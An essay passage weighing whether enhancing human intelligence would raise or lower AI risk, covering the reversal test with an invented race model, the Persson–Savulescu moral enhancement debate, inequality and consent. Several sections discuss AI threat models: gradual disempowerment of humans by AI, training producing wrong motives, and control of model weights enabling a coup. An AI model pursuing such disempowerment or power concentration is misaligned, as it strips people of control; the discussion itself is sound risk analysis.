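This suggests that people with 50 more IQ points wouldn't automatically choose to work on alignment. If they chose careers in the same proportions as clever people do now, far more of them would build AI than work on making it safe. But they might see things that today's mathematicians don't, so the claim that understanding makes a danger feel closer could still be true.

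### When the reversal test fails

The reversal test treats the risk as depending on one quantity, intelligence. But intelligence affects several kinds of work, and it may affect them unequally. In an invented example, dangerous AGI has a 4% chance of arriving each year, a solution to alignment has a 1% chance, and a permanent, enforceable ban has a 3% chance. Whichever comes first settles the matter. The chance that it is dangerous AGI is roughly that event's share of the total:

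4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 3) = 50%

| Level of intelligence | Dangerous AGI | Alignment | Ban | Chance that dangerous AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 4% | 1% | 3% | 50% |
| Higher, and all research goes twice as fast | 8% | 2% | 3% | 62% |
| Higher, and alignment goes ten times as fast | 8% | 10% | 3% | 38% |
| Lower, with slower research and worse government | 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 57% |

If all research doubles in speed, the risk rises even though alignment research speeds up as much as dangerous work, because politics takes as long as before. Alignment research would have to go five times as fast to keep the risk at 50%. If it went ten times as fast, enhancement would reduce the risk. That could happen if alignment research is held back by the lack of a few exceptionally able people.

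Someone who expects all research to double in speed can answer the test by arguing that less intelligent governments would bungle a ban, while more intelligent researchers wouldn't make voters change their minds any faster. If so, today's level of intelligence would be safer than a slightly higher or lower one, and preferring it wouldn't be status quo bias.

They could also accept that lower intelligence would be safer. If slower research left the chance of a ban at 3%, the risk would fall to about 36%. Benson-Tilsen denies in his first line that less intelligence would reduce the risk, but he gives no argument. His claim is false for a large enough drop in intelligence, since people who couldn't build computers would be in no danger from AI.

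He himself notes another answer, which is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could weaken society's ability to control any dangerous technology. Bostrom and Ord think of such disruption as temporary, like that of switching to metric units, but even a temporary loss of control over AI could have permanent effects.

Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their reversal test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and Benson-Tilsen has gains of 30 or 50 IQ points in mind. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that they missed a way of answering the test, and that it suits fewer situations than they thought. A race between dangerous and protective work is a good reason to accept the second claim. The test is still useful against people who dislike enhancement and can't say why, but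 the effect on the danger from AI depends on whether enhancement speeds up dangerous or protective work more.

### Cleverer without being kinder

Philosophers had a similar dispute before AI became the main worry. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent without also making them more moral could help somebody destroy humanity. According to Harris's *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), their argument includes these steps:

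1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and scientific progress makes it increasingly possible for a small group, or even one person, to harm millions, for example with biological weapons.
3. In a huge population, a few people are bound to want to.

They concluded that people urgently needed moral enhancement, through drugs or genetic changes that made them more altruistic or fair, and that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement without it. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their warning that education alone might soon enable a "single satanic character" to wipe out all life on Earth.

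To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that one person in ten million, or about 800 people, would like to destroy civilisation, and that doing so takes an IQ of at least 145, which about one person in 740 has. Roughly one of the 800 could then do it. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, one person in 44 would be clever enough, so about 18 of the 800 could do it. The number of people clever enough to stop them would rise just as steeply, from about 11 million to 180 million. But if the defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only a 15% chance of stopping all 18. To be as safe as before, they would need a 99.4% chance of stopping each one.

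Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), replied that moral enhancement of this kind would require great scientific advances, which cognitive enhancement might make possible. She also thought Persson and Savulescu undervalued science when they compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain. Fenton answered that the gain isn't small for people who live with disease or crop failure. She added that declining to enhance people is also dangerous if dealing with climate change in time requires more capable scientists.

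Fenton also noticed that the argument implies an optimum level of intelligence, above which more intelligence does people harm. The reversal test challenges claims of this sort. Persson and Savulescu can pass the test, because they thought even the ordinary growth of knowledge was bad for humanity overall, but this view commits them to regretting a good deal of education and science.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris argued that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and that stupid or incompetent people with access to terrible weapons are also dangerous. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu agreed that incompetence is dangerous, but they had claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary to remove the danger, not sufficient. The genetic evidence partly supports Harris, since variants that raise intelligence tend to go with less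 antisocial behaviour, but don't seem to go with more compassion.

*The current debate* considers Persson and Savulescu's later defence largely successful, but says they did not answer one of Fenton's main objections, which is that moral enhancement depends on cognitive enhancement. The paper proposes developing the two together. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, likewise argue that holding back cognitive enhancement threatens the development of moral enhancement.

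### The same gap in AI

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes the problem as a gap between humanity's collective cognitive and moral abilities. People who worry that AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment see a similar gap. In both cases, the power to act grows faster than the ability to direct it toward good ends, so the obvious advice is to slow the first or speed up the second. Fenton's objection to slowing down also applies to both. Alignment researchers want capable models to study and, increasingly, to do some of the research, so slowing AI development could also slow the work meant to make it safe.

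Persson and Savulescu feared a malicious few among billions of fairly decent people, whereas the fear about AI is that training will typically produce the wrong motives. The closest match to those few in AI is a careless or malicious developer. A law that bound nearly every developer might still fail because of one it missed, just as moral enhancement might fail if a few people escaped it. Fenton reports that Persson and Savulescu endorsed making moral enhancement compulsory.

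Benson-Tilsen's list includes a version of their argument. A three-year-old who suddenly gained both an adult's strength and an adult's self-control wouldn't do much harm, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. If wisdom is largely independent of IQ, laboratories that raise IQ because it is easy to measure may similarly make humanity more powerful without making it wiser. Benson-Tilsen has answered elsewhere that wisdom is partly a difficult intellectual task, so more intelligent people should be better at it. This is plausible for foreseeing consequences, but less so for self-control, which clever people often lack.

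### Would everyone else lose control?

Even if enhanced people were decent, ordinary people might gradually lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover if each improvement eroded human influence a little more. Economies and governments might slowly stop serving people, and by the time anyone objected, it could be too late to reverse the change.

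Millidge thinks the same could happen with enhanced humans once society depended on their decisions. They could put much of the wealth they created into producing more people like themselves, creating an exponential feedback loop.

kh expects power to shift much less than it would with AI, and gives several reasons in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Enhanced people would be slow to arrive and expensive to bring up. The size of the brain would limit their abilities, whereas a company can always buy more computers. They would grow up in many families, schools and countries, so no single organisation would own them all. And they would need the same air, food and water as everybody else, so they could hardly make the world uninhabitable for other people without harming themselves. A program can run on any suitable computer and might do perfectly well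 on a planet without plants.

kh also expects people with an IQ of 100 to remain employable for a long time. Suppose an enhanced woman could do research worth $500 an hour, or as much clerical work in an hour as four ordinary clerks who earn $20 each. If she did the clerical work herself, she would save $80 and lose $500, so she hires the clerks. But if a company can run another copy of an AI for $1 an hour, it has no reason to save the AI's time for research. It can use one copy for the research and another for the clerical work, and the clerks can't live on what they would have to charge to compete.

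People can have jobs and still have little influence, though. Medieval lords depended on their peasants for food, yet the peasants had very little say in how the lords governed. Ordinary people would have more leverage than peasants did, because they could vote and go on strike, but they might need advice from enhanced people to use it well.

The limits kh describes also apply to each enhanced person, not to the number of enhanced people. On Millidge's cost estimate, a programme with enough money could produce 10 million a year. By the time the oldest were twenty, there would be 200 million of them. They would be only about 2.5% of humanity, but they would outnumber ordinary people with an IQ above 145 by at least eighteen to one. Unlike a few thousand enhanced researchers, they would presumably hold most of the important positions in science, business and government.

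*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a larger assumption for enhancement than for AI, because kh and Benson-Tilsen both expect genetic methods to use up the available variants and then stall, perhaps for decades, which would give laws and customs time to catch up. Until then, personal ties should offer some protection. kh imagines a network in which a few links of affection connect nearly everyone. The first enhanced generation would have unenhanced parents and probably unenhanced siblings, but their great-grandchildren might know hardly anyone unenhanced.

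### Would society split in two?

In the discussion of kh's note, someone worried about a society divided between a very intelligent caste and everyone else. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would probably be bad but thought it very unlikely within a few generations. He estimated that laboratories can currently use genetic effects that control only around 20% of the variation in IQ, so even parents who wanted a separate caste couldn't produce children within a narrow range of IQ. He admitted that this argument needs numbers to be very convincing.

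If the enhanced group gained 15 IQ points on average and varied as much as other people, about 16% of ordinary people would still be above its average. With a gain of 30 points, this falls to 2.3%, and with 50 points, to about one in 2,300. At 50 points, the natural variation that Benson-Tilsen relies on would no longer make the two groups overlap much. Many families would have to choose smaller gains to fill the gap.

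Bostrom and Ord also apply their reversal test to inequality. They ask whether, if only the rich could afford enhancement, society would be better off if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Few people would say yes. They also ask whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read as long as only elites had access to education. These comparisons suggest that inequality alone doesn't justify a ban, because an elite's inventions can benefit everyone. But Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is limited here. Making a person of average welfare either better or worse off increases inequality, so that person's current level really is a local optimum for equality. Brain damage would also presumably reduce the power of the rich, while enhancement would increase it, so someone worried mainly about domination could consistently dislike enhancement much more than brain damage.

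Benson-Tilsen wants governments to fund open research, prevent monopolies and perhaps give parents vouchers. The vouchers shouldn't be tied to particular genetic choices, because he doesn't want officials deciding which children are desirable. Another participant suggested, half seriously, a genetic lottery if supply were limited. Either measure would help keep the technology from becoming a privilege of certain families, but neither would help people who were already adults when it arrived.

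### Choosing for people who can't agree

Children can't agree to their own enhancement. Bostrom and Ord mention the objection that changing embryos is a form of tyranny of the living over the unborn. They respond by asking whether parents should have less control than they do now. Parents already influence what their children will be like by choosing a partner, deciding when to conceive, taking vitamins in pregnancy and bringing the children up. Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias in anyone who objects to more control but wouldn't want less. They note that the philosopher Michael Sandel may not have this bias, because he seems to think parents already exert too much control.

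The purpose of the control matters as well as the amount. Parents who want a clever child can still let her become a gardener, but people running a programme that created children to solve alignment would care a great deal about what those children did with their lives, and would be tempted to pressure any who lost interest. Such a programme would also undermine kh's picture of people growing up in all sorts of families with nobody in charge. Benson-Tilsen warns that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on AGI.

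Moral enhancement makes this problem harder. He is much more comfortable with raising ability than with choosing personality, because changing personality interferes with values that nobody understands well, and a state might prefer obedient children. Persson and Savulescu's remedy for malicious people could therefore give a government more power over everyone's character. Adults can at least refuse treatment, unless their government or employer makes refusal impossible.

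### Could a small group seize power?

kh argues that monopolies come much more naturally with AI than with enhanced humans. Whoever controls an AI system's weights can put any number of copies to work on the same plan, while a politician planning a coup would have to win over enhanced citizens one by one.

Benson-Tilsen is less sure that enhanced people would stay dispersed. The first ones might have more in common with each other than with anyone else, and form a close community. They could then share mistaken beliefs about AI and fail to notice each other's errors, and the public might trust them too much to object. They could do harm without conspiring. If most of them sincerely believed they could build AGI safely, they might persuade everyone else to let them.

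Rivalry between governments could make a power grab more likely. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a country that fears another's secret enhancement programme might rush to build AGI to avoid falling behind. Sharing the enhancement technology would reduce that fear, but governments usually share useful technology with rivals only when they trust them or can't keep it secret.

The small research team that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have less of the protection kh describes, because its members would all work in one institution. A large, scattered population might lose it too if some of its members built AI systems that could replace the clerks, soldiers and officials whose cooperation they would otherwise need.
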